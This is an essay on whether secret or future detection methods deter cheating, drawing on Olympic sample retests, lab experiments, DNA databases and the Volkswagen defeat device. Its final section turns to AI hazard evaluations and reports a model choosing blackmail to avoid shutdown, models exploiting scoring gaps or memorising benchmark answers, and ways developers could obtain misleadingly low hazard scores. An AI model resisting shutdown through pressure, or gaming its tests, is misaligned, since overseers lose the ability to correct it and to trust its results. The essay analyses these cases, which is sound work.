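In some rounds the students knew the exact probability of detection. In others they knew it was one of two equally likely values, such as 5% or 15%. In the rest they knew the two values but not how likely each was. At the end, the computer picked two rounds at random, and the students tossed a coin or rolled a die to decide the outcome of any risk they had taken. The table shows how many of the 44 students took the extra money when they knew the size of the fine.

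| Midpoint of the detection probability | Exact probability | Two values, even odds | Two values, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 30 | 32 |
| 30% | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| 50% | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| Total (out of 132) | 75 | 60 | 52 |

Uncertainty about detection reduced risk-taking by almost a third. But most of the fall came when the odds were even, which left the overall probability unchanged. Hiding the odds as well made a smaller difference, which was only marginally significant across the whole experiment (p = 0.07). The students may have disliked a gamble inside a gamble more than not knowing the odds.

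The stakes were a few dollars, and Baker and colleagues warn that people may treat large risks differently. The ranges were also at most 20 percentage points wide, whereas an athlete wondering about tests in 2036 may have no idea whether his risk is 1% or 60%.

Whether a person sees cheating as a way to gain something or to avoid a loss could matter too. The students were deciding whether to add to money they already had. Baker and colleagues cite tax experiments in which people who would otherwise owe more tax were more likely to claim a dubious deduction than people who were due a refund. An athlete about to lose his funding may resemble the taxpayer who owes money, and uncertainty about detection may be less likely to deter him.

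### When doubt might reassure

The clearest sign that ambiguity can backfire comes from a 1991 laboratory experiment on tax evasion by Casey and Scholz, which Barnum and Nagin describe. Vague information about the risk of getting caught made people less willing to cheat when the risk was around 10%, but more willing when it was around 90%. Casey and Scholz called these "boundary effects". Someone who estimates his risk at 10% can have overestimated it by at most ten points, but may have underestimated it by far more. At 90% the opposite is true, so uncertainty mostly gives him reason to think the risk is lower than his estimate.

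In *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk*, Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern in college students making hypothetical choices and in serious adolescent offenders whom researchers followed into adulthood. In both groups, ambiguity deterred people when the probability of detection was low and had the reverse effect when it was high. Loughran and colleagues had no direct measure of ambiguity for the offenders, so they inferred it from how much each person's estimates of risk varied between types of crime.

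A later study by Pickett and colleagues found no significant deterrent effect of ambiguity, although a higher perceived risk did deter. Barnum and Nagin point out that the study estimated a single effect across all levels of risk. If ambiguity deters some people and encourages others, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

In 2020, Barnum and Nagin showed 1,147 American drivers three 15-second videos of a car exceeding a 70 mph limit. After each video, the drivers estimated their chance of getting a ticket, rated how sure they were of that estimate on a six-point scale, and said how likely they would be to drive that fast themselves. Each step towards "very unsure" lowered the stated likelihood of speeding by 2.5 percentage points, about as much as a nine-point increase in the perceived chance of a ticket.

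This effect came almost entirely from drivers who thought a ticket unlikely. Among those who put the chance at 18% or less, each step lowered the likelihood of speeding by 3.4 points, compared with only about 0.9 points among those who put it higher. Barnum and Nagin's coefficients therefore imply that the effect nearly disappears at higher estimates, although they describe it as a reversal. In the student experiment, ambiguity still deterred when the probability of detection was around 50%. The evidence that ambiguity deters at low risks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it encourages offending at high ones.

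If athletes are like these drivers, most of them are probably in the range where doubt helps, since the research that Backhouse and colleagues reviewed found that athletes think detection is unlikely. Barnum and Nagin chose the 18% line because it marked off the lowest third of the drivers' estimates, so it has no special meaning for sport.

### Drink-drivers who could not be sure of jail

Midgette, Loughran and Tahamont (2021), in *The Impact of Ambiguity-induced Error in Offender Decision-making*, studied people arrested for drunk driving. A supervision programme tested them for alcohol and punished violations with a short stay in jail. For some participants the programme relaxed its zero-tolerance rule, so they could no longer be certain that a violation would bring punishment. After 30 days they were 27 to 28 percentage points more likely to have broken the rules, an increase of 84 to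 93%, which implies a rise from about 30% of participants to nearly 60%. The study measured actual violations rather than stated intentions.

Still, relaxing a rule also makes it more lenient, so some of the increase may have come from a lower risk of punishment rather than from uncertainty about it. The participants were also unsure what would happen after a positive test, whereas a secret method leaves athletes unsure whether they will test positive. An anti-doping agency can keep its methods vague while making the ban for a positive result clear.

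Barnum and Nagin suggest that doubt may also explain why several American probation programmes did no better than ordinary probation in trials. The programmes promised swift and certain punishment but tested for drugs on random days, which may have let participants hope to escape. Poor implementation may also explain the results. By contrast, South Dakota's programme tests drink-drivers very often and on a fixed schedule, and researchers have linked it to a 9 to 12% fall in arrests for impaired driving.

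Barnum and Nagin therefore recommend predictable enforcement, such as speed cameras, on dangerous expressways and random enforcement on quiet roads. In anti-doping, the equivalent would be to publicise tests that almost always work and say little about those that often miss doping. If a laboratory can detect a steroid months after the last dose, keeping that test secret only lets users hope they won't be caught.

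### A secret that nobody suspects

A secret test can't deter an athlete who doesn't suspect it might exist. If he is sure that his drug is undetectable, he sees no risk of being caught, however good the laboratory is. In the summer of 2003, for example, the authorities' silence about THG helped them catch users but gave nobody at the World Championships in Paris a new reason to stop.

The blood test for CERA, which laboratories introduced only after the 2008 Beijing Games, had a similar history. The athletes caught by retests had competed without any warning that might have deterred them. Once the cases became public, other athletes could learn that CERA could now be detected and switch to something else. They could also conclude, more broadly, that any drug may become detectable soon after a competition. The number of positives does not show which lesson athletes took.

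An agency can announce that it has a new test without naming the drug, which is an option between silence and full disclosure. Suppose 100 athletes dope, 20 with each of five drugs, and a laboratory develops a test that catches half the users of one drug.

- If the laboratory says nothing, it catches ten athletes and deters nobody.
- If it names the drug, 20 athletes face a 50% risk and can stop or switch. The other 80 learn that the new test does not threaten them.
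- If it announces the test but not the drug, all 100 face a risk of 10%, because there is a one-in-five chance that the test covers their drug.

Whether a vague announcement deters more athletes than naming the drug depends on how much risk they will accept. If a perceived risk of 8% is enough to stop them, the vague announcement deters all 100. If they need 15%, it deters none of those who judge by the average risk, although it may still deter those who are ambiguity-averse. Because a vague announcement spreads the risk across all the athletes, it is a stronger deterrent when laboratories have several new tests. With tests for three of the five drugs, every athlete would face a 30% risk.

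Traffic policing offers some support for announcing checks while hiding the details. Barnum and Nagin recommend varying the place, day and time of sobriety checkpoints and telling the public clearly that they exist. They cite the success of random breath testing in Australia. Baker and colleagues suggest publicising short, intensive campaigns of random stops. But such campaigns can also increase the real chance of a test, so their success doesn't show how much drivers' uncertainty about the details contributed. American athletes' preference for unpredictable testing doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty either, and it concerns when testers will come, not what laboratories can find.

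Announcements may also create less uncertainty than officials expect. Before showing drivers the speeding videos, Barnum and Nagin told some that budget cuts had reduced police patrols and others that a new governor had promised to increase them. The promise of more patrols raised drivers' estimates of the chance of a ticket by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the video. It hardly changed how sure they were of those estimates, and it had no significant effect on how likely they said they were to speed. Based on the study's other results, that likelihood would be expected to fall by only about two to four points, which a comparison of this size could easily miss.

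### How quickly the fear fades

Once a laboratory reveals a secret test, athletes are less unsure about what it can detect. Direct evidence from sport on how much this weakens deterrence is hard to find. The nearest comparison is with police crackdowns, in which a force suddenly sends more officers to an area or threatens more arrests. According to *Using Crackdowns Constructively*, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman regards crackdowns as a form of "bluffing", because they make enforcement seem more widespread than it is.

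In Sherman's 1990 review of police crackdowns, 15 of the 18 case studies showed an initial deterrent effect. In most of the longer crackdowns, the effect soon began to fade, sometimes even though the police stayed. However, all five studies with data from after the crackdown found that some deterrence continued, and in two it continued for longer than the crackdown had lasted. Sherman concluded that short crackdowns that move from one target to another might work best. But some crackdowns merely pushed crime elsewhere, and in one pattern the targeted crime fell and then rose dramatically.

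An anti-doping agency could copy the short crackdown by announcing a burst of retests in one sport, then another, without saying which drugs it was looking for. But athletes would learn about the danger differently from drivers. A driver who passes the same corner every day soon notices that the police have gone. An athlete who has heard nothing about his frozen sample for several years still knows little about whether it will stay negative. His fear might therefore fade more slowly, or he might simply stop thinking about the sample.

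An agency could also bluff by announcing tests that it does not have. Suppose an athlete thinks there is a 50% chance that an announced test is real, and that a real one would produce a public case in any given year with a probability of 60%. If a year passes without a case, he should lower his estimate to:

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

After two years it falls to about 14%, and after three to about 6%. The same reasoning applies to a real test that catches nobody, or whose cases stay confidential. To keep a threat credible, the agency needs occasional convictions, but each one may reveal more about the method, because an athlete who contests a positive result will want to know how the laboratory reached it.

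### What insiders know

Some athletes have doctors or suppliers who know what the laboratories can detect, while others have to guess. Baker and colleagues note that rules that seem uncertain to beginners may seem certain to experienced offenders. In the speeding study, people who drove more often were surer of their estimates. Secrecy may therefore worry a young athlete who buys pills online but barely trouble a champion with a professional doping programme, who does more harm to the sport.

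Insiders don't know what future tests will detect either. They can also be wrong about what current tests can detect, as users of the steroid THG were.

The reply is correct, but only the most distant part of the threat remains. Suppose an ambiguity-averse athlete without connections perceives a 14% risk of being caught by today's undisclosed methods and another 14% risk from tests that might arrive in eight years. With a punishment of 100 and a discount rate of 25% a year, his discounted expected punishment is about 16. An insider who has learned that today's methods can't find his drug faces only the later risk, which brings the figure down to 2.3. At a discount rate of 5%, the two figures are about 23.5 and 9.5. Future tests can therefore still deter a patient insider, though he may also hear which drugs the laboratories are developing tests for and choose a different one.

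## Whether behaviour changed once later detection became possible

Surveys and experiments can't show what athletes do when a laboratory stores their own samples. Retests of samples from the Summer Games since 2008 caught many athletes who had passed the first test, but they don't show that other athletes stopped doping. The best evidence that stored samples change behaviour comes from criminals whose DNA the police keep, but those criminals already know about the test.

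To show that retesting deters doping, a study would have to find a fall in doping that better tests, more tests or a change of drugs can't explain. One way is to compare athletes whose samples go into storage with similar athletes whose samples do not:

effect of storage = change in doping where samples are stored − change where they are not

Suppose doping falls from 12% to 8% among athletes whose samples are stored and from 12% to 9% among those whose samples are not. Storage then accounts for only one of the four percentage points. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) reports that long-term storage is not standard at continental championships, where the federations have to pay for it. Researchers could partly make this comparison by setting those championships against the Olympics. But the Olympics also have bigger prizes and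 more testing, and researchers would still need a measure of doping that does not depend on the tests.

### Sixty-one weightlifters

Weightlifting has the most detailed record of retest results. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues counted 61 lifters from 13 countries whose samples from the 2008 Beijing or 2012 London Games tested positive on retesting. They were roughly 12% of the about 515 lifters who competed at the two Games. Thirty-four of the 61 were medallists, including nine champions, and they had won more than a third of the 90 weightlifting medals. In the men's 94 kg class in London, all three medallists and five other lifters failed the retest.

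In 58 of the 61 cases, the laboratory found Oral-Turinabol, another steroid called stanozolol, or both. Chemists published findings on long-term metabolites of these drugs in 2012 and 2013, too late for the first analysis of samples from either Games. For some steroids, the new methods doubled the time during which use could be detected.

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues conclude that the lifters had stopped taking the drugs early enough for the traces known at the time to clear, and that this worked until the methods improved. Their conclusion is reasonable, given how many negative results turned positive for the same two drugs, and it supports Schneier's claim that dopers fit their drug use to the tests they know about. But we can't tell from the retests what each lifter intended, and some may have followed a coach's schedule without knowing much about detection windows.

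The same cases are also evidence against deterrence, because these lifters doped even though the IOC was already storing Olympic samples. But retests, like interviews with dopers, can only identify athletes who were not deterred. A retest can't distinguish a lifter who stayed clean because he feared being caught later from one who would never have doped.

IOC (2017) lists the sanctions from the Beijing and London Games, and at least seven athletes, six of them weightlifters, appear on both lists. Ilya Ilin of Kazakhstan won gold at both Games, and the IOC sanctioned him for both in November 2016. The storage of samples did not deter these athletes at either Games. The delay in detection probably made the second offence easier, because Ilin had no positive test from Beijing to learn from and no ban to keep him out of London.

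### What the lifters could have known

The IOC had been storing samples since 2004, but before the 2008 Beijing Games weightlifters had few examples to suggest that anyone would use stored samples against them.

By the 2012 London Games, an athlete considering doping had much more evidence that his samples might be retested. In October 2008 the IOC announced that it would retest Beijing samples, particularly for CERA. *Une dizaine de résultats suspects à Pékin* (tsr.ch, 2008) reported that the IOC's medical director, Patrick Schamasch, said athletes with a bad conscience would do well to own up immediately. In November 2009 the IOC sanctioned five athletes, including Rashid Ramzi of Bahrain, who lost his gold medal in athletics. This happened more than two and a half years before London, so athletes competing there had probably heard about it.

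However, the five were three track and field athletes and two cyclists. Weightlifters have little use for a drug that improves endurance, so they could have thought the news did not apply to them. To be deterred, they had to infer that tests for their own drugs might follow. The 36 London lifters either did not infer this or thought the risk worth taking. There is no record of what any of them knew, so the cases are weaker evidence about athletes who have had the threat explained to them.

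The lifters who competed in Rio in 2016 had even more warning. That March, the IOC announced that it was retesting samples from Beijing and London, and in July it sanctioned a Ukrainian and a Turkish lifter. Yet five of the eight Rio athletes whose positive retests the ITA announced in 2026 were weightlifters. One of them, the Lithuanian bronze medallist Aurimas Didzbalis, also tested positive before the London Games and at the 2017 world championships, according to the Associated Press. Five of the eight samples contained metandienone, whose long-term metabolite had been known for ten years. Traces of the drug last for weeks or perhaps months, so if these findings stand, the athletes who tested positive for it had probably taken it after the March announcement.

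### Positive rates from Beijing to Rio

If retesting deterred athletes, one might expect each Games to produce fewer positive retests than the one before. The table gives the published figures for the two completed programmes and shows London at two stages.

| Games | Samples retested | Cases | Cases per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 1,053 | 65 | 6.2 |
| London 2012, by November 2017 | 584 | 44 | 7.5 |
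| London 2012, final | 2,727 | 73 | 2.7 |

The first two rows come from the IOC and the last from ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022). The London figure for 2017 leaves out five cases from a separate investigation of Russian athletes. The Beijing figure includes five cases from 2009, and without them the rate is 5.7.

The two London rows describe the same athletes at the same Games, so the fall from 7.5 to 2.7 can't reflect a change in behaviour. Doping appears to have more than halved between Beijing and London if only the final figures are compared, but to have risen if the first and second rows are compared.

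The positive rate varied mainly because of which samples the IOC chose to retest. It started with athletes who were likely to compete in Rio. That first round found 23 positives in 265 London samples, or 8.7%, and about 7% in 454 Beijing samples, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative. The IOC then added all medal winners. Inside the Games reports a total of 98 positives from 1,243 samples after two rounds, which implies a rate of 8.6% in the second. Later rounds covered many more athletes. Subtracting the second row of the table from the third leaves 29 cases in 2,143 London samples, a rate of 1.4%.

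Russian athletes show the same pattern. In March 2017 the IOC reported that it was retesting another 138 London samples, from 111 athletes, as part of the Russian investigation. By November the investigation had led to five cases. Russia had 21 London violations, more than any other country, but the earlier rounds had already found most of them.

The timing of a retest also affects the rate of positive results. Laboratories have only a limited amount of each athlete's urine, so the IOC says it prefers to wait for a new test unless it has a good reason to go ahead. Retests are therefore concentrated just after a scientific advance and on the athletes most likely to fail. This is sensible for catching dopers, but it makes the results a poor guide to how many athletes dope.

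The ITA counted ten positives from Rio retests in January 2026 and added an eleventh, an Egyptian weightlifter, in March (ITA, 2026). Neither announcement gives the number of samples retested, and the rate depends heavily on it. Eleven positives from 400 samples would be about the same as London's final rate of 2.7%, while eleven from 2,700 would be about 0.4%.

Even a low rate for Rio would not show that athletes had become more cautious. Most of the London cases came from the long-term steroid test. As the ITA points out, the Rio laboratory already had this test for its first analysis in 2016. It could therefore immediately catch the kind of doper who had escaped in London. Many of the athletes most likely to fail were also absent, because sports federations had barred Russia's entire weightlifting team and all but one of its track and field athletes.

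Samples from Tokyo can be retested until 2031 and those from Paris until 2034, so it is too early to compare either with the earlier Games. We may also learn very little from a small programme. Before Tokyo, Australia retested 100 stored samples from potential Olympians and Paralympians and found no positives, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *No positive tests reported in the re-analysis of long-term storage samples*. With 100 negatives, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which is higher than London's rate.

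### Weightlifting after the retests

Weightlifting is a natural place to look for an effect of retesting on behaviour, since it lost more medals than any other sport. The ITA collected 3,068 samples from weightlifters in 2025 and found seven abnormal results, according to FrancsJeux's *Weightlifting continues to make progress in the fight against doping* (2026). That is about 0.2%, compared with 0.78% across all sports in 2024.

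But the sport changed in several ways at once. In 2017 the International Weightlifting Federation (IWF) suspended nine national federations for a year because each had at least three violations from the Olympic retests. It also limited team sizes for the Tokyo Olympics, so that a country with 20 or more violations since 2008 could send one man and one woman, while a country with fewer than ten could send four of each. A lifter's old sample could now take places away from his teammates, which gave his federation a strong reason to stop him from doping. Unlike the retest of a retired champion, these penalties affected people who were still competing.

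Enforcement also became more honest. An independent investigation found that Tamás Aján, the IWF's president until 2020, had disclosed the planned dates of out-of-competition tests, possibly to certain countries or athletes. Under his leadership, the federation delayed telling 18 lifters from Azerbaijan about their violations, and they won medals in the meantime. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues also describe 130 samples that the federation collected but did not process. Some lifters may have doped because they expected the federation to protect them, whatever risk they saw in stored samples.

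A low positive rate may also mean that lifters have changed drugs. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues warn that athletes who now see the old steroids as risky may choose substances with shorter detection windows. Storing samples taken at the Olympics can't help if the drug has left the body before the athlete arrives, which is one reason to also keep samples from the months before a Games. The IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* reports a budget of up to $5 million for keeping such samples from before the Tokyo Games.

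Russia's doping programme similarly responded to the new test for Oral-Turinabol by switching drugs and continuing to dope. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Moscow laboratory, published the drug's long-term metabolites with another chemist in 2012 while also supplying steroids to Russian athletes. Richard McLaren, who investigated the programme for WADA, reported in 2016 that Rodchenkov's steroid mixture had contained Oral-Turinabol and that trenbolone replaced it after the London Games.

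### What happened after the biological passport

The Athlete Biological Passport is the closest comparison in sport. Its software flags blood values outside the range predicted from the athlete's earlier samples, and experts judge whether doping is the likely explanation. Like a retest, it makes an old sample useful later and can catch a doper whose drug no laboratory detected. It differs from a retest in that it starts to work while the athlete is still competing and he knows it exists.

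Cycling introduced the passport in 2008, and blood values changed soon afterwards. An extreme proportion of young red blood cells is a sign of EPO use or transfusion. In 2010, Mario Zorzoli and Francesca Rossi, who worked for the UCI, published UCI figures in which the share of riders' samples with this sign fell from around 10% in the early 2000s to 2 or 3%. The timing suggests that riders responded to the passport, although cycling was also testing more and had just been through several scandals.

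In *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes During Two Major International Events* (2020), Raphael Faiss and colleagues estimated how common blood doping was at the 2011 and 2013 athletics world championships. They compared the distribution of blood values in 3,683 samples with those expected from clean athletes and from athletes using small doses of EPO. This method can estimate how many athletes doped even if none of them failed a test. Among endurance athletes, the estimate was 18% in 2011, the year athletics adopted the passport, and 15% in 2013. The difference was not statistically significant, so the results are compatible with a modest fall or none.

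Race times are further evidence, because blood doping makes endurance athletes faster. Sergei Iljukov and colleagues, in *Association Between Implementation of the Athlete Biological Passport and Female Elite Runners' Performance* (2020), found that leading Russian women ran more slowly after the passport came into use. Better hiding alone doesn't easily explain this, since a runner who hides the same amount of doping should run just as fast. But bans removed some of Russia's best runners in the same years, and Russia's team was suspended from international athletics in late 2015. We therefore can't use the slower times to isolate the passport's effect on those who kept running.

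### Smaller doses

Fewer extreme blood values do not necessarily mean fewer dopers, because athletes can take smaller doses more often and stay within their expected ranges. Marty and colleagues heard that riders did this after the passport was introduced, and Westmattelmann and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the passport seemed only to keep doping within limits.

Riders in those years could gain a real advantage from doping while staying within those limits. In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping* (2011), Michael Ashenden and colleagues injected ten volunteers with small doses of EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The total amount of haemoglobin in their blood rose by about 10%, roughly what an athlete would gain from transfusing two bags of blood, but the passport software did not flag any of them. Later versions of the software may do better.

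This is still a partial success. A rider who halves his dose probably gains less from it and risks his health less, and clean rivals have a better chance against him. Goetsch and Salzmann allowed for this response by letting their athlete choose how heavily to dope. But the riders could adjust their doses because they knew what the passport measured. An athlete facing a future test does not know how small a dose would escape detection, or whether another drug would be harder to detect. He may reduce the dose anyway as a precaution, or decide that guessing is pointless.

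### Offenders whose DNA the police keep

Police DNA databases provide the causal evidence that sport lacks. Police store offenders' DNA profiles and compare them with traces from later crime scenes. Because governments have expanded these databases on particular dates, researchers can compare people who were added with similar people who just missed being added.

In *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (2017), Jennifer Doleac compared prisoners released shortly before and after several American states extended their databases to cover them. Violent offenders in the database were 17% less likely to be convicted of another crime within five years, and property offenders were 6% less likely. She also found that larger databases reduced crime rates.

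The fall in convictions probably understates the fall in reoffending, because DNA also makes repeat offenders easier to convict. Suppose 50 of 100 released prisoners reoffend and the police convict half of them, giving 25 convictions. If DNA raises the chance of conviction to 60% and convictions still fall by 17%, only about 35 people have reoffended, a fall of 31%.

In 2005 Denmark expanded its DNA database, and the share of people charged with crimes who were added to it rose from about 4% to about 40%. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (2021), Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared people charged before and after the change and estimated that being in the database reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42%. They also estimated that a 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by more than 2%, so a rise from 30% to 33% would reduce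 it by over 20%. Offenders in the database were more likely to find work or enrol in education, which suggests that many were giving up crime and not just hiding it better.

These are large effects on real behaviour. They show that keeping biological evidence can deter people, including those with a criminal record, who might seem hard to influence. They also fit the view that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, since the databases did not lengthen sentences.

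The comparison has two weaknesses when applied to retesting, though. First, the offender knew that DNA matching worked and that the police had his profile, so he did not have to imagine a technique that might arrive in eight years. Second, a match could lead to his arrest soon after the next crime, whereas a doper's stored sample contains evidence of what he has already done, which laboratories may be unable to detect for years. The closest equivalent in sport would be to tell an athlete that a working test already covers his drug and that the laboratory will use it on every sample he gives.

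### The tests that carmakers could not see

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a defeat device, in this case software that detected the official emissions test. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road. The software could detect the test because the procedure was public and always the same.

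A week later, the EPA told carmakers in a letter that it would add tests under conditions that drivers might meet in normal use. It did not describe the tests. Christopher Grundler, who ran the agency's transportation office, told reporters that companies did not need to know what the tests were, only that the agency would be keeping their cars a little longer.

The new tests soon found more problems. In November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in larger diesel engines, including some in Audis and Porsches. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose emissions software in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups from the 2014 to 2016 model years. These cases show that undisclosed tests can detect cheating, but they don't show that such tests prevent it, because engineers had designed most of these vehicles before the letter went out.

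There are some signs that firms responded. In October 2015 Volkswagen withdrew its application to sell its 2016 diesels because they contained software it should have disclosed. Fiat Chrysler changed the software in its 2017 diesels before the EPA approved them. But both companies were already under investigation and needed the agency's permission to sell the cars. A better test of deterrence would be whether firms that nobody had accused began to build cleaner cars after the letter. Researchers could compare the gap between laboratory and road emissions in models designed before and after September 2015.

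Even if the gap had shrunk, it would be hard to attribute the change to the test's secrecy. Volkswagen paid billions of dollars in penalties and stopped selling diesel cars in the United States, and prosecutors charged some of its managers. A carmaker that became more careful may have feared those penalties more than an unknown test. It could also expect the EPA to run that test before approving the car, when a bad result would still prevent it from selling the model at all.

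## How AI developers can fit a model to a known hazard test

Volkswagen's software could recognise the official emissions test because the procedure was public. AI developers know many hazard evaluations just as well, since researchers publish some and the developers write others themselves. A model can look safer on a known evaluation than it is for several reasons, most of which don't require cheating. One company has trained models on close imitations of its own hazard test, but it said so publicly. There appears to be no documented case of a developer doing this in secret.

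### Accidents, shortcuts and cheating

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data by accident. Researchers call this contamination. A developer can also deliberately train a model on the test's questions or close imitations of them.

Safety training can make test results misleading too, because it may stop a model from doing something dangerous in the situations a test covers but not in similar situations it leaves out. Testers may also wrongly conclude that a model can't do something because they gave it too little time or marked its correct answers as wrong.

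Whether any of this is misconduct depends mostly on what the developer knows and tells others. The boundaries in the table are a judgement, not an established rule.

| What happens | Ordinary development if the developer | Misconduct if the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions leak into training data | tries to filter them out and reports what it missed | knows about the leak and presents the score as clean |
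| The developer trains towards a published test | says so and relies on other tests | presents the score as independent evidence |
| Safety training fixes only the tested behaviour | wanted a general improvement and checks for one | knows the problem remains and cites the test as proof that it has gone |
| Weak testing misses what the model can do | lacked time or skill and explains how it tested | held back on purpose |

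A developer can also get a low score honestly by making the model less dangerous. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi writes that Anthropic's model of that name is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats partly because its training avoided those subjects. If that is right, the model should also score lower on a test that nobody has written yet.

### Why developers want low scores on hazard tests

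A developer wants a high score on most tests, because it helps to sell the model, but usually wants a low score on a hazard evaluation. A high score there can trigger extra safety measures, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its policy set a threshold for a model's ability to do AI research. If a model exceeded that threshold, the company had to argue that the model was well enough aligned or monitored to keep the risk acceptable.

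Public rankings give developers another reason to want low scores. The testing company Gray Swan compares models on 17 indicators of risk, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. One indicator is how often a model exploits a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company with a low rate could easily advertise it.

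The reversed incentive also changes what a leak does. If the answers to a test of dangerous biological knowledge get into the training data, the model will probably score higher and look more dangerous, so the developer has good reason to remove them. If the leak instead describes a test of how the model behaves under pressure, the model may recognise the situation and behave well, which makes it look safer.

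Weak testing is probably the easiest way to get a low score, because it requires less effort and no deceit. Developers do look for errors in a test when those errors count against them. Anthropic found mistakes in the airline section of a customer-service test, corrected them and sent the corrections to the test's creators. Opus 4.5 scored about 70% on the original test and 87.8% on the corrected one. In a hazard evaluation, mistakes that lower the score would make a model look safer, so its developer would have less reason to look for them.

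Evidence from ordinary benchmarks shows that test material gets into training data and that developers can tune a model to a known test. Developers therefore have the opportunity to fake a low hazard score, but this evidence can't show that any of them want to.

### Three models that remembered the answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from public code repositories. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before a programmer fixed it. It passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created in 2024.

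The company had used one of its models, GPT-5, to question three others about each problem: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. For at least some problems, all three models reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have leaked them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

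This looks like accidental leakage, since developers commonly train on the repositories that the problems come from. OpenAI does not report what share of the 500 problems each model had seen, but a second part of the audit gives some idea of how much the leaks could matter. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned.

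If all 82 problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could not score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the audit classed as almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on the full benchmark. Some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, but in one case the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced the missing detail.

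*SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but the company's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken as well. It warns that such flaws can also distort the case for a model's safety.

### Public and held-out questions

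A held-out test, whose questions the evaluator keeps from the developer, should show whether a model is overfitted to a public test. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 52.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Pro is substantially harder, so leaked answers cannot explain the whole 29-point gap.

Evaluators could make a fair comparison by splitting one set of questions at random, publishing half and keeping the other half secret. If a model scored 80% on the public half and 70% on the secret half, leakage or deliberate training would be the likely explanation. In a test of dangerous behaviour, the warning sign would be a lower rate of harmful actions in the public scenarios, such as 1% compared with 10% in the secret ones.

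### The best of 27 versions

A developer can improve its score without training on the test if it tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Its data covered two million of these comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers.

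The Arena's organisers let a few companies test versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This did not break the Arena's rules, but most competitors did not know the option existed. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which has models in the Arena, and they acknowledge this.

The same selection would work on a hazard evaluation. Suppose a developer has 27 equally dangerous versions of a model, each with a 5% chance of doing something harmful in any test run, and runs each version 100 times. There is a 64% chance that at least one version will misbehave no more than once. The developer could publish that version's result, a rate of 1% or less, without having made the model any safer.

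Singh and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from training on Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The test uses the same kind of questions as the Arena, so much of the gain may come from familiarity with them. The researchers want the organisers to publish every score permanently to stop selective reporting. A similar rule for hazard evaluations would have to cover the high scores that developers would prefer to leave out.

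### What system cards disclose

Developers describe their tests in a system card, a document that they publish with a new model. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic explains how it tried to keep test questions out of the training data:

- It removed documents that contained at least five exact pairs of questions and answers from a test.
- For longer tests, it removed documents with too many word sequences in common with the test.
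- It filtered out documents with a "canary string", a distinctive series of characters that marks text as unsuitable for training.

The filters still missed some material. On one question from a mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 made an early error that left it adding 27,903 and 32,768. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the question. Anthropic then found reworded questions and official solutions from the competition in the training data. In *Benchmark Contamination*, hugobowne's notes on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describe some leakage as inevitable.

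This disclosure is useful, but it mainly concerns tests where a leak would make the model look more capable than it is. To interpret a hazard score, readers also need to know how closely the safety training resembled the safety tests.

### Training on imitations of the blackmail test

The closest known case of a developer fitting a model to a hazard evaluation involves tests that Anthropic introduced in 2025. In the best-known scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it is about to be shut down and that it could blackmail an executive to prevent this. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

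Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did far better. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 runs of an expanded version of these tests. The card also says that safety training had grown to cover behaviours "broadly similar to some of those tested here", but that phrase doesn't specify how similar the training was.

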